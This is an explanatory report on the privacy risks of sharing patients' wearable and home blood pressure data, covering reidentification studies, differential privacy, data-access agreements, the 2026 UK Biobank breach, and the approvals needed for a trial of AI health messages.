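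Even allowing for these reservations, raw motion data identifies people much better than daily totals do. Ruth's app receives step counts, which are of little use for recognising her. A trial might keep the raw signal so that researchers could later develop better ways to detect falls or tremors, and that file would need much stronger protection.

### Heart traces and glucose readings

In a 2023 journal article, Chikwetu and colleagues reviewed 72 studies on identifying people from wearable sensor data. Fifty-seven of the studies reported the share of people correctly identified, and in all but four of those it was between 86 and 100 per cent. Identification took only a second or two of data in some studies, and no more than five minutes in any that reported a minimum.

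These figures are less alarming than they look. Sixty-eight of the studies had 73 or fewer participants, and the other four had between 206 and 421. Picking the right person out of a group that small is much easier than picking them out of millions. The review also included only studies that demonstrated identification, which would tend to leave out failures. Most studies collected all their data in one session or in sessions close together, so they could not show whether the patterns last. One result suggests that they can, because software still recognised five firefighters from their heartbeats after up to six months, but five people is a very small group.

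Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, tried to make the test more realistic using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They combined five public datasets and reported the total number of people as both 106 and 109. The attacker had ECGs from some of these people, did not know who else was in the data, and could answer "unknown".

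Their headline accuracy was 85 per cent, but it fell to 74 per cent in the scenario they call realistic, where the attacker has only partial knowledge. At the confidence threshold they preferred, the software wrongly matched 15.6 per cent of outsiders to someone in the database and failed to recognise 12.8 per cent of the people who were in it. The attacker's ECGs also came from the same datasets as the targets'. A real attacker would more likely have a trace from Ruth's watch and want to find her among hospital recordings, which is harder.

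For glucose, Hallaj and colleagues list a 2021 study by Herrero and others that reached 86.8 per cent accuracy in recognising people from one research dataset of continuous glucose monitor readings. This suggests that a person's glucose curve, with its changes after meals and dips overnight, is fairly distinctive. Nobody seems to have run the same test on readings from a home blood pressure cuff, which produces only a couple of numbers a day. Judging by the evidence from activity totals, it would probably be hard to use such readings to recognise Ruth in new data, though an exact copy of them would still identify her.

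Attacks are also becoming easier to carry out. The method in *Slice it up* (2025) needs no training data. It compares two signals while allowing for stretches in time, and can rank 10,000 people by similarity in about two minutes on one processor core. It perfectly matched short segments of smartwatch data, but two of the three datasets used to test it were synthetic.

### When a match does not supply a name

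All these experiments show that software can link one record to another. Hallaj and colleagues call much of this "pseudo-reidentification", which means detecting a pattern unique to one person without linking it to that person's identity. An attacker may know that Patient 7 in one file is Participant 212 in another, but would still need a file with names in it to learn that this person is Ruth.

Matching records does not by itself identify a patient, which is a serious objection to the more alarming readings of the evidence. Hallaj and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an outsider with neither the study's key nor patients' records would get from a match to a name. Chikwetu and colleagues are more worried, but they agree that matching alone is not reidentification. In every study they reviewed, the researchers had a complete list of participants, and none tried to name someone without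 one.

The size of the group also matters. Suppose that software compares Ruth's signal with other people's and wrongly declares a match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons. WristPrint's results for an hour of walking imply a lower rate, about 0.008 per cent, because each outsider had 226 chances to match somebody.

| Whom the attacker searches | People | False matches at 0.1% | False matches at 0.008% |
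|---|---|---|---|
| A study about the size of WristPrint | 350 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| All users of a popular app | 10 million | 10,000 | About 800 |
| App users of Ruth's age in her area | 500 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

In a small study, a match is probably right. In a search of 10 million people, the software would return thousands of false matches for Ruth at the higher false-match rate and hundreds at the lower one. But an attacker who also knows her age and area need only search 500 people. Across many searches of that size, about two in three matches would be correct even at the higher rate, provided the software always found the right person when she was there. Safe Harbor leaves these details in the file, so they can make an otherwise weak biometric match useful to an attacker.

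False matches can hurt people too. An insurer or employer that trusted the software could treat Ruth's neighbour as having uncontrolled blood pressure because her walk resembled Ruth's.

How well removing Ruth's name protects her depends on who receives the file. A stranger would have to find sensor data with names attached, perhaps in a leak, but a company that sells watches already has such data, along with millions of customers' ages and addresses. Na and colleagues describe an employer that holds its workers' names and step data because it runs a wellness programme. If a health organisation sent it deidentified records of the same workers' activity and diagnoses, the employer could try to match the two datasets. It would have to search only a few thousand people rather than 10 million, and would know many of their personal details. For such recipients, pseudo-reidentification is very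 close to actual reidentification.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is aggregation, which replaces detailed data with totals or averages. Replacing Ruth's raw motion data with daily totals removes most of what makes her movement recognisable, but also what a researcher would need to study tremor, gait or the timing of sleep. Na and colleagues recommend combining the data of several people, which protects each of them better but makes it impossible to study how one patient responds to advice.

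In *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026) suggest that research funders set a minimum level of aggregation for each type of sensor. If aggregation would ruin the data, they suggest keeping it in repositories that vet anyone who applies for access. Kumar also worked on WristPrint. The proposal seems sensible, because a study of daily exercise doesn't need 25 measurements a second.

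Adding random noise is another option, but its effect depends on the amount and kind of noise. In *Slice it up*, noise greatly reduced the risk of matching and only moderately harmed stress detection. When Wang and colleagues added noise to heart traces, the attack's accuracy fell only from 74 to 72 per cent. Noise that protects against one attack may fail against a better one.

Differential privacy is a way of adding noise that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much the output can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that one contains Ruth's data and the other does not. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every possible set of results S,

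Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

and the same holds with the datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε is small, anyone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether Ruth took part, whatever other data they have. That last condition is the main advantage over k-anonymity, which depends on guessing what an attacker knows.

Differential privacy works well for statistics about large groups but cannot produce a faithful copy of one patient's record. Suppose the clinic wants to publish its patients' average upper pressure, with every reading limited to between 80 and 200. If there are 1,000 patients, changing one person's reading can move the average by at most 0.12 points. At an ε of 1, a standard method adds noise of about that size, too little for a doctor to notice. With ten patients, the noise would be about 12 points, enough to make the average nearly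 useless. For Ruth's own reading, it would be about 120 points, so 146 could come out as 30 or 260.

A series of readings needs even more noise, because the guarantee has to cover all of Ruth's readings together. If a procedure protects each morning's reading separately with an ε of 1, the protection for 90 mornings can weaken to an ε of 90, which is practically no guarantee.

Synthetic data are meant to avoid this problem. Software learns the patterns in the real dataset and generates invented patients who share them. Without a formal privacy guarantee, the software may reproduce a real patient too closely, so Ghasemizade and colleagues generated synthetic versions of the Vermont data under differential privacy, which provides one. They then checked whether the synthetic data produced the same results as the real data. One test measured how well a model could predict students' stress from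 the survey data, where an R² of 1 would be perfect. The other used the ring data to measure how much a student's stress score changed with each extra hour of sleep above that student's own average.

| ε | Largest factor the guarantee allows (e^ε) | Prediction of stress (R²) | Effect of an extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | No guarantee | 0.71 | −0.897 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.39 | +0.130 |
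| 5 | 148 | 0.68 | −0.316 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 0.69 | −0.214 |
| 20 | About 485 million | 0.64 | −0.944 |

Ghasemizade and colleagues favour an ε of 5 as a compromise. With that setting, prediction was almost as good as with the real data, but the apparent benefit of sleep shrank by about two-thirds. At an ε of 1 it changed direction, so a researcher would have concluded that students who slept more were slightly more stressed. If Ruth's trial released synthetic data of this quality, other teams could use them to develop software and plan analyses, but should not use them to judge whether an AI message lowered anyone's blood pressure. Rare events are especially likely to be lost or distorted, including cases that developers need to test an emergency warning, such as a reading of 190 after a week in the 140s.

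An ε of 5 is also a fairly weak guarantee, since it allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a person's data as without them. The practical case for these settings depends more on failed attacks. At an ε of 10, the team tried to work out whether eight particular records had been in the real data, and did little better than chance. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one attack on eight records and gives less assurance than a small ε would.

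Sharing Ruth's data as daily totals with few personal details would protect her reasonably well and still serve many studies. For research that needs the raw signal, none of these methods can provide both full detail and a strong privacy guarantee. Such research has to rely on controlling who receives the data, including through contracts that forbid reidentification.

### The test that would settle the real-world risk

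Nobody has measured how often an attacker could correctly identify the person behind a deidentified series of readings under ordinary conditions. An experiment could measure this if about 1,000 participants in a real trial agreed to let researchers try to identify them. The organisers would mix the volunteers' deidentified records with those of a much larger group and give the file to two independent teams.

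One team would act as an outsider, with no list of participants and access only to public information and data that anyone can lawfully buy. The other would act as a watch company, with named readings from a million customers, including some volunteers. Those readings should come from a different device and be at least a year old, so that the software has to recognise the person rather than match the device or the week.

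Each team would submit a name, or "don't know", for each record it had studied. Someone who held the key would count the correct, wrong and "don't know" answers. The organisers would repeat the exercise with raw signals, 20-minute blocks and daily totals, and with and without age and area, to find out which details made the records easier to identify.

If the outsiders identified nobody and the company identified hundreds, the law would have good reason to treat the two recipients differently, as the EU's Court of Justice already allows. If neither team correctly identified any of the 1,000 volunteers, the result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 people per million. The organisers would also have to repeat the test as the software improved, because nobody can recall a dataset once others have downloaded it.

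## Whether data-access agreements control what recipients do

Before releasing data from Ruth's trial, the people who run it can make researchers sign a data-access agreement, a contract that sets who may use the data, for what purpose and under what safeguards. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site advertised the health records of 500,000 British volunteers. Researchers had obtained the records through institutions that had signed such agreements.

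### What an agreement contains

The records came from UK Biobank, a research database that gives approved scientists worldwide access to its volunteers' health data. In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's report on the breach. The report describes much of the standard contract. The table applies similar clauses to Ruth's trial, supposing a university wants the data.

| Clause | What it would require | How the trial might learn of a breach |
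|---|---|---|
| Parties | The university signs and answers for its staff | A copy turns up at an institution that never signed |
| Permitted purpose | Research on sleep and blood pressure only | A paper or patent does not match the application |
| Named users | Only the people listed may open the data | An unlisted author appears on a paper; a shared password is harder to spot |
| Security | Encrypted storage and a two-step login | An inspection, or a leak |
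| No reidentification | No attempt to find out who Patient 7 is | Rarely, unless somebody talks |
| No onward sharing | No copies for other institutions, companies or websites | A copy appears online and the trial can trace it |
| AI training | No records pasted into public chatbots, and no release of a trained model without permission | A released model reproduces a patient's readings |
| Publication | Publish the findings, without figures for very small groups | Trial staff read the papers |
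| Deletion | Destroy every copy, including backups, when the project ends | Only an inspection would show it |
| Audit | The trial may inspect computers and records | The university refuses |
| Penalties | Loss of access, a ban on the university, damages | This clause works only if the trial uses it |

Clauses about what researchers publish are the easiest to check. UK Biobank compares papers and patents with the approved application and looks for authors who are not on the project's list. The clauses that matter most to Ruth, on copying, reidentification and deletion, are harder to check because they cover what happens on recipients' computers.

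### A request for Ruth's data

Suppose a sleep researcher wants to know whether people sleep less before their blood pressure rises. She asks for all 23,000 participants' daily blood pressure readings and hours of sleep, their exact ages and ZIP areas, and the raw signal from their watches.

If the trial copied UK Biobank's procedure, its staff would first check that the applicant's university has a record of health research, that she works there and that neither she nor the university is under sanctions. An access committee would then decide whether the project is health research in the public interest. The committee could also approve less data than she requested, perhaps only daily figures and five-year age bands.

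The university then signs, because a promise from the researcher alone would not bind her employer. UK Biobank does not negotiate its contract. When the trial releases the data, it gives this project its own set of patient codes, so Ruth might be Patient 7 in one release and Patient 3,318 in another. Two research teams can't simply join their files by code, and if a copy leaks, the trial can tell whose it was.

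Each year the university reports on progress and confirms who has access. When the project ends, typically after three years, the researcher publishes her findings, returns her results to the trial, deletes the data and confirms the deletion in writing. The committee can refuse access until the data are released. After that, the trial depends mostly on what the university reports about itself.

### Three forms of access

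The lightest arrangement is a limited data set, which HIPAA allows a clinic to share for research without patients' permission if the recipient signs a data use agreement. The clinic must remove names, street addresses, record numbers and device serial numbers, among other identifiers, but may keep exact dates and full ZIP codes. Ruth's reading of 190 over 115 would keep its date, 10 October 2026, which is useful to researchers who study timing and to anyone who wants to match the reading with another file. The recipient must promise not to identify or contact patients. A clinic that learns of a pattern of breaches must act on it, but HIPAA does not require the clinic to look for breaches.

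LaPointe and Merrill (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring Program Components and Short-Term Hypertension Control*, used what they call "a deidentified, limited dataset" on 1,464 patients who sent in readings from home blood pressure cuffs. This phrase combines two categories that HIPAA separates, since a limited data set is still protected health information while deidentified data are not. A university review board waived consent because it considered the risk to patients minimal. Blood pressure control at 12 weeks was 15 per cent more common among patients who measured regularly, although those patients may also have been more likely to take their tablets. One of the two authors works for the company that ran the programme, so the data were not released to an unrelated recipient.

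AI-READI, a diabetes study funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), shares data with people it doesn't know. Participants wear glucose and activity monitors, and the project planned to enrol 4,000 of them by November 2026. Hallaj and colleagues, who designed its access system, wanted to keep the data open without relying on deidentification alone. For the public version, which leaves out sex, race, medicines and ZIP codes, a user must:

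- prove her identity through her institution;
- accept a licence that forbids reidentification, sharing outside her institution and "using models that remember the dataset";
- confirm the main terms word by word;
- let the project publish her name and her intended use, where participants can read them.

Users do not need a committee's approval, and each receives files with a unique watermark. They had accessed the data 422 times by April 2025. The full version of the data, which includes the sensitive details, requires a separate signed agreement.

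The watermark should discourage a researcher from passing on a copy that can be traced to her. It would be less useful against someone who borrowed her password, because it would identify her instead. Reformatting the numbers might remove it altogether.

In a secure environment, sometimes called an enclave, the researcher works on the data holder's computers and takes away only her results. Hallaj and colleagues consider this perhaps the safest arrangement, but it costs more, excludes people who don't know how to work in one and makes it harder to combine datasets. Its safety also depends on somebody checking what the researcher takes away, because a file named "results" could contain 23,000 patients' readings instead of a single average.

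A limited data set would be the quickest option to arrange for the Ohio project, but it would give the trial team the least information about what happened to the readings afterwards. A licence like AI-READI's would help the team trace a leak. Only a secure environment could stop the researcher from taking a copy of the readings.

### When a model remembers the data

Deleting the file may not be enough if the researcher has trained a model on it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts the examples better, and a large model can store unusual examples almost word for word. If a model trained to continue series of blood pressure readings is given Ruth's 144 over 88 and 147 over 90, it should predict something in the high 140s. If it predicts 190 over 115, it has probably memorised her Saturday night reading. UK Biobank's committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that people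 could extract participants' data from trained models in this way, but it gave no measured rate.

NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) addresses this risk for the genetic data in its controlled repositories and the attached health data. NIH treats a generative model trained on such data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may build one if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste controlled data into a public AI tool. For Ruth's trial, that last rule may be the easiest to break, since a researcher could ask a chatbot to tidy a messy spreadsheet without thinking of this as sharing.

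The notice would cover Ruth only if her trial also collected DNA and deposited it with NIH. The rule is blunt, because even a model that has memorised nothing must be deleted. NIH called it a stopgap until it could issue fuller guidance.

In December, NIH (2025) made a broader proposal to require controlled access for many kinds of data from research it funds, including individual trial data and "personal health data", which covers vital signs and exercise logs. Ruth's readings would fall into both categories. A trial could release them openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement provided for it. Repositories would have to review each request before releasing data, and registration would not count as controlled access. AI-READI's public version has no such review, so a future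 study that shared data the same way would probably need participants' explicit consent to open sharing.

Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH has published them in its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). There was no sign of a final policy by early December.

Since April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled repositories. The Justice Department lists these countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A separate Justice Department rule restricts deals that would give those countries, or people tied to them, bulk health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the data are deidentified. Some research is exempt. A trial with 23,000 participants exceeds that threshold, so its organisers would need legal advice before licensing the data to a hospital in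 Beijing. The rule does not address misuse of data within the US.

### The UK Biobank breach

UK Biobank had no such ban, and hospitals in China were among its approved users. From 2012 it let researchers download deidentified data to their own computers, and by mid-2024 it had supplied copies to more than 4,000 projects. It then moved most work to a secure online platform and blocked downloads of its own files. Because journals expect researchers to publish results, UK Biobank still let them export files they had created themselves, and nobody checked those files first.

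On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most either offered help with analysis or sold statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

| Institution that had access | What the listing offered | How the data got out |
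|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Tables covering all 500,000 participants, with coded diagnoses | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, and a screenshot of participants' codes | Unexplained; the dataset behind the listing matched another project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital |
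| Tongji Hospital | Tables with some health outcomes | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's login |

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered participants' records on the platform and exported them as if they were results. That broke its Material Transfer Agreement with each institution, which forbids giving or selling the data to anyone unauthorised. The two logins also broke the rule that only registered researchers may use the platform. The accounts in the last column come from the hospitals, and UK Biobank could not verify them independently.

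Alibaba removed the listings. In April Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told volunteers that "we were advised that no sales had been made" (*A message to our participants*). According to the June report, UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although a contractor working for it obtained an extract connected with the Tongji listing.

UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji hospitals, though it may reconsider the bans on Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when the investigation ends. It ordered Second Xiangya to delete its UK Biobank data and began closing the projects there and at Tongji. The June report mentions no fines or claims for damages. Britain's data protection regulator has enquired into whether a third party committed a crime.

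The government also asked UK Biobank to suspend the whole platform, which it did on 23 April. More than 28,000 researchers, nearly all uninvolved in the breach, received notice that day. Some faced missed thesis deadlines and lost calculations that were still running.

None of the official accounts mentions data from wearables. UK Biobank holds detailed activity data from wrist sensors, but its report describes the exported material as tables, so a leak of the raw motion signal is unlikely. The tables could still have contained activity summaries. Computing's *UK Biobank data listed for sale in China in apparent breach* reported that the data may have included "lifestyle factors", and ruling out activity summaries would require a full list of the exported columns.

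UK Biobank missed its planned September reopening. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, had announced a phased return from that month, with no downloads at first. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over in early 2027. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November, Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening", which suggests the return was under way or close. UK Biobank's help page was still turning away new applications.

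### Whether anyone enforces the agreements

Nebeker and colleagues argue that most data use agreements have no process for enforcing the ban on reidentification. They say the usual penalty is loss of funding, which matters little to a recipient NIH does not fund. They cite a federal advisory committee's 2020 recommendations, not a count of agreements or breaches, so "most" is an expert judgement. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, raised a similar concern about genetic data and recommended that NIH proactively monitor researchers' compliance.

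UK Biobank's experience mostly supports doubts about whether data-access agreements control what recipients do. Its own searches missed the listings, and the independent expert who reviewed the case thought UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off. About 700 institutions with expired agreements had not confirmed that they had deleted their data. Some have probably deleted the files and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank can't tell which.

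A year earlier, in March 2025, NHS England, which supplies UK Biobank with hospital records, audited the paperwork for 25 randomly chosen recipients, including one in China. It found the contracts and approvals in order and rated the risk low, but objected that UK Biobank never asked recipients how or where they had destroyed the data. An audit of documents could not have found a shared password, and the hospitals that later lost control of the data might well have passed.

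Contracts also do little to prevent careless disclosure. Journals often ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers have accidentally posted participants' data with it. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, said that such data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year".

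However, UK Biobank did enforce its agreement once it knew of the breach. Within days it had traced the listings to particular projects by comparing the data with its own records, and the contract gave it clear grounds for the bans. Hospitals that lose access for everyone because one person lent out a password have a strong reason to watch their staff. The reopening gives UK Biobank further leverage, because Collins has made access conditional on completed training, annual reports and deletion of data from finished projects. This may prompt many of the 700 institutions to complete their paperwork. Data suppliers can also apply pressure. Under terms agreed with the bodies that supply family doctors' records, UK Biobank will not give researchers newly linked records until its output checks are in place.

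It is harder to show that the threat of punishment deters people. UK Biobank has had tens of thousands of users and knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that person's cooperation. That is some evidence of good behaviour, but a researcher who secretly looked up a neighbour would not have reported it. The agreement did not deter the two people who used colleagues' logins, and neither was a registered user whom UK Biobank had vetted.

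The better argument for agreements is that they make research possible. A clinic that could not set conditions would probably refuse to share daily readings, or would remove so much detail that nobody could study how patients respond to advice. UK Biobank credits its shared data with thousands of discoveries. Its volunteers seem to accept the arrangement even after the breach, since only 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. A contract is probably enough for Ruth's daily totals, but the trial would do better to keep the raw signal from her watch on its own platform and check any data that leaves it.

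### What audits would have to show

The most useful evidence may be the platform's logs, which UK Biobank has obtained back to mid-2024 but warns may be incomplete. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* that the June report appeared without an analysis of how many users had downloaded files and what data those files contained. Three exports among tens of thousands of users would look like isolated theft, while hundreds would mean that researchers routinely ignored the contract.

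Logs can't show what happened to the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. For those, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of recipients and search their computers and backups. The sample needs to be larger than NHS England's. If a share q of recipients break the rules, the chance that an audit of n recipients includes none of them is about

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of recipients breach their agreements, an audit of 25 recipients has a 60 per cent chance of finding no breach. An audit would need to cover about 150 recipients to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If inspectors visited 150 of the 700 institutions that had not confirmed deletion and found no leftover data, as many as about 14 of the 700 could still hold copies.

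UK Biobank could test whether the threat of inspection deters misuse by telling a randomly chosen half of its projects that inspectors will visit within the year, then counting how often each half tries to export participants' records. The new output checks would record and block those attempts, so the experiment would put few people at risk. A data holder could also add a few invented patients to each release, using different ones each time, and search for their records on marketplaces, on code-sharing sites and in the output of AI models. If one of these records turned up for sale, the data holder could tell which project had leaked it without waiting for an anonymous email.

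## What must be approved before a trial and when the model changes

Several bodies must approve Ruth's trial before it can start. Suppose her clinic and the maker of her app plan the full version, in which 23,000 people get AI messages, AI messages reviewed by a clinician, or neither.

### Research or routine improvement

Clinics often try out new software without asking an ethics committee. If Ruth's clinic switched on the messages for all its patients and tracked complaints for a month to fix problems, most institutions would call this quality improvement. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A trial that assigns patients to groups at random, so that other clinics can learn whether the messages work, clearly fits this definition. Britain's Health Research Authority similarly asks whether a study assigns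 people at random, whether it departs from standard care and whether its findings should apply elsewhere.

The FDA's rules cover any study in people of whether an unauthorised device is safe or effective, so a clinic can't avoid review of such a study by calling it an improvement project. These rules don't cover wellness products, however, and the main federal ethics rules apply only to research that the government conducts or funds and to institutions that adopt them voluntarily. A company with a wellness app and no federal money could therefore send bolder messages to a random half of its users and compare the results. No federal law would require an ethics committee to review the plan, though state law or the company's own policy might.

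### Ruth's trial, step by step

The institutional review board (IRB) would examine the protocol, the consent form and the recruitment material. It has to find that the investigators have kept the risks low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given what they could learn from the trial.

The consent form should tell Ruth that her group is chosen at random, that the AI may be wrong, whether anyone watches her readings, and who may use her data later. It should also tell her whether the model could change during the year. The clinicians who review messages are participants too. If the investigators plant errors for them to find, they can't reveal which messages contain them, but the board would probably want the clinicians to agree beforehand to a study that includes planted errors.

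If the messages make the app a device and the FDA has not authorised that use, the agency's rules on investigational devices also apply. The requirements depend on whether the study poses a "significant risk", which for software mainly means a potential for serious harm to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The sponsor of a nonsignificant-risk study must explain to the IRB why the risk is not significant. If the board agrees, the sponsor does not have to apply to the FDA, but must still obtain consent, monitor the study and keep records. A significant-risk study also needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA, which has 30 days to respond to the application. The FDA can overrule a board's finding that a study's risk is not significant.

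A trial of messages that describe Ruth's week and suggest a walk would probably count as nonsignificant risk, although a careful board would ask whether the messages could falsely reassure patients. If the messages could tell her to take two tablets, the investigators would probably have to apply to the FDA. The risk judgement covers the study as well as the app, so the same app might pose a significant risk in a trial of frail patients where nobody checks the messages, but not in a trial of healthier patients with a nurse on call.

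The clinic also needs permission to use health records. HIPAA normally requires Ruth's signed authorisation, which investigators often include in the consent form. But they have to search records to find people to invite, before anyone has signed. An IRB can waive authorisation for the search if it poses minimal risk to privacy and the investigators could not practicably do the research without the waiver.

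Finally, the investigators enter the trial in a public registry, with its planned size and main outcomes, so that readers can later check whether they changed the outcomes after seeing the results. US law allows many device trials to be registered up to 21 days after the first participant joins, but leading medical journals require registration by the time that participant joins. Those journals also require a data-sharing statement. Investigators may decline to share data, but those who intend to share must specify which data, when, with whom and on what terms.

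| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | An IRB, often the institution's own | A committee under each country's law | A research ethics committee, plus Health Research Authority approval for the health service in England |
| Device permission | The FDA's for significant risk; the IRB's for nonsignificant risk | An application to each country. Most software studies can start once the country validates it, unless the ethics committee objects or national law is stricter; Class III software needs full authorisation | 60 days' notice to the medicines regulator, which may object, if the device is not yet marked for this use |
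| Records without patients' consent | Waiver from an IRB or privacy board | National law, within the GDPR | In England and Wales, support from the Confidentiality Advisory Group |
| Registration | Federal law and journals' rules | Mainly national and journals' rules | Ethics committee's conditions and journals' rules |
| Substantial change during the trial | IRB approval first, and often the FDA's if the risk is significant | Notice to each country, then normally a 38-day wait | An amendment, reviewed by the ethics committee and, for the device, the medicines regulator |

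The EU column covers studies that a manufacturer runs to obtain the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements. Academic studies not aimed at obtaining the mark mostly follow national rules, which differ more.

### The MyWay IQ study

A British diabetes study needed all four of the UK approvals in the table. *Study protocol for an open-label, single-arm, mixed methods feasibility study* (Dickson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of MyWay IQ at general practices in Greater Manchester. The software contains about 70 predictive models. It advises clinicians, not patients, on which type of diabetes someone has, which medicine is likely to work and which complications to expect.

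A research ethics committee in the north of Scotland reviewed the study as a whole. The Confidentiality Advisory Group considered whether diabetes specialists could open patients' records without asking each patient. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was involved because the company wanted to market the software in a higher risk class than its earlier, simpler version. The Health Research Authority approved the research in the health service.

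| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2022 | Entry in a public trial registry |
| 8 January 2024 | Ethics committee's approval |
| 27 August 2024 | Health Research Authority's approval |
| 28 August 2024 | Recruitment of clinicians begins |
| 24 October 2024 | Date on version 5 of the protocol |
| March 2025 | Clinicians start using the software with patients |
| 8 September 2025 | Planned end of the study |
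| 5 October 2025 | Publication of the protocol |

More than seven months passed between the ethics committee's approval and the Health Research Authority's, during which an AI company might release two or three new models. Dickson and colleagues complain that each body wanted a different submission, which placed a "substantial administrative burden" on the team, and they advise others to allow time for it.

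The planned protection for patients was fairly thorough. Four diabetes specialists, called validators, would first try the software on real records in a simulated clinic. A safety board of three diabetes experts, independent of the company, would then decide whether the study could go ahead, and would meet monthly during it. During live testing, the validators would check each patient's record before and after the appointment. If they found a problem, the clinician would not open that record in the software until someone had fixed the problem.

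The safety board had three diabetes experts but no statistician or software specialist. Diabetes experts can recognise a bad drug recommendation, but they may be less likely to notice that an update has made such recommendations slightly more common. Ruth's trial, with thousands of participants and a language model, would need both a statistician and a software specialist on its board.

My Way Digital Health, which makes the software, sponsored the study. It helped design the study and received results as they came in so it could improve the product. According to the protocol, it had no input into data collection, management, analysis or interpretation, although its staff would be co-authors. This separation was incomplete, because the company's own platform held the data and pseudonymised them before researchers received them. An outside group could hold the data instead, at some extra cost.

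The practices told patients about the study by letter, email or text message, and patients could opt out. Only the clinicians gave written consent, because the researchers did not regard the patients as participants. Not asking patients for written consent is easier to defend when a clinician makes every decision than it would be in Ruth's trial, where the AI writes to her directly.

### What the protocol has to specify

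SPIRIT is a checklist of what investigators should put in a trial protocol. In 2020 Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues published SPIRIT-AI, which added 15 items for trials of AI. Other groups have since written DECIDE-AI (2022), for small early studies in live clinics, and CHART (2025), for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The 2025 update to SPIRIT added more on public access to protocols, analysis plans and data. These reporting standards are not laws, but journals and ethics committees can require them.

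The entries below are invented for Ruth's trial. Most of the rows correspond to SPIRIT-AI items, while stopping rules come from the general checklist.

| Subject | What the investigators might write |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, and the instructions, medical sources and settings around it |
| Inputs | Two seated readings each morning, from the same cuff all year |
| Missing or bad data | No weekly average from fewer than five mornings; a repeat measurement for any implausible reading |
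| Output | A summary and lifestyle advice, never a change of dose |
| Human role | Which nurse reads flagged messages, with what training and how soon |
| Error analysis | Two clinicians grade a random sample of messages, plus every message from the week before a serious harm |
| Stopping rules | Who can pause the trial, and at what number of harms |
| Access | Whether outsiders may test the model or see its code |

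Inputs need this much detail because devices measure different things under the same name. Emmott, Nafie and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Fit-for-Purpose Considerations for Patient-Generated Health Data*, point out that many wearables add up all activity and report it as "steps per day". They also expect blood pressure readings to be less reliable when patients take them than when staff do.

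FDA officials have advised companies to decide in advance how they will handle missing data at every level of a trial, according to RAPS's *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*. For Ruth, the levels could be one skipped morning, a week with too few readings and a missing final measurement. She may skip mornings because she feels ill, so an average of the remaining readings could make her look healthier than she is. In the Singapore dosing study, Sumner and colleagues asked patients with high blood pressure to make a six-hour recording at home, but too few complied for the team to analyse the results. The researchers had to fill gaps in the home data with clinic readings.

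One common stopping rule ends a trial early only if the difference in serious harms between groups exceeds three standard errors. If 38 of the 7,700 people in the usual-care group had suffered a serious harm halfway through the year, the board would wait until about 70 people in the AI group had been harmed. With a limit of two standard errors, the board would act at about 58, but it would also stop more trials of harmless products, especially if it looked at the data every month. Neither limit would be reached if a single patient fainted after the AI told her to double her dose, so the protocol should also let the board pause the messages after one serious harm that someone can trace to them.

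SPIRIT-AI has no item specifically about dangerous home readings, so the investigators have to decide how soon a nurse must call a patient whose blood pressure cuff shows 190/115 mmHg.

This creates a problem in the usual-care group, whose readings also reach the trial's computers. If nurses ring those patients too, the group gets better care than usual and the trial may underestimate what the AI adds. But without the calls, the investigators would be failing to act on evidence of danger. Most ethics committees would presumably prefer that nurses ring, even if the result is less informative.

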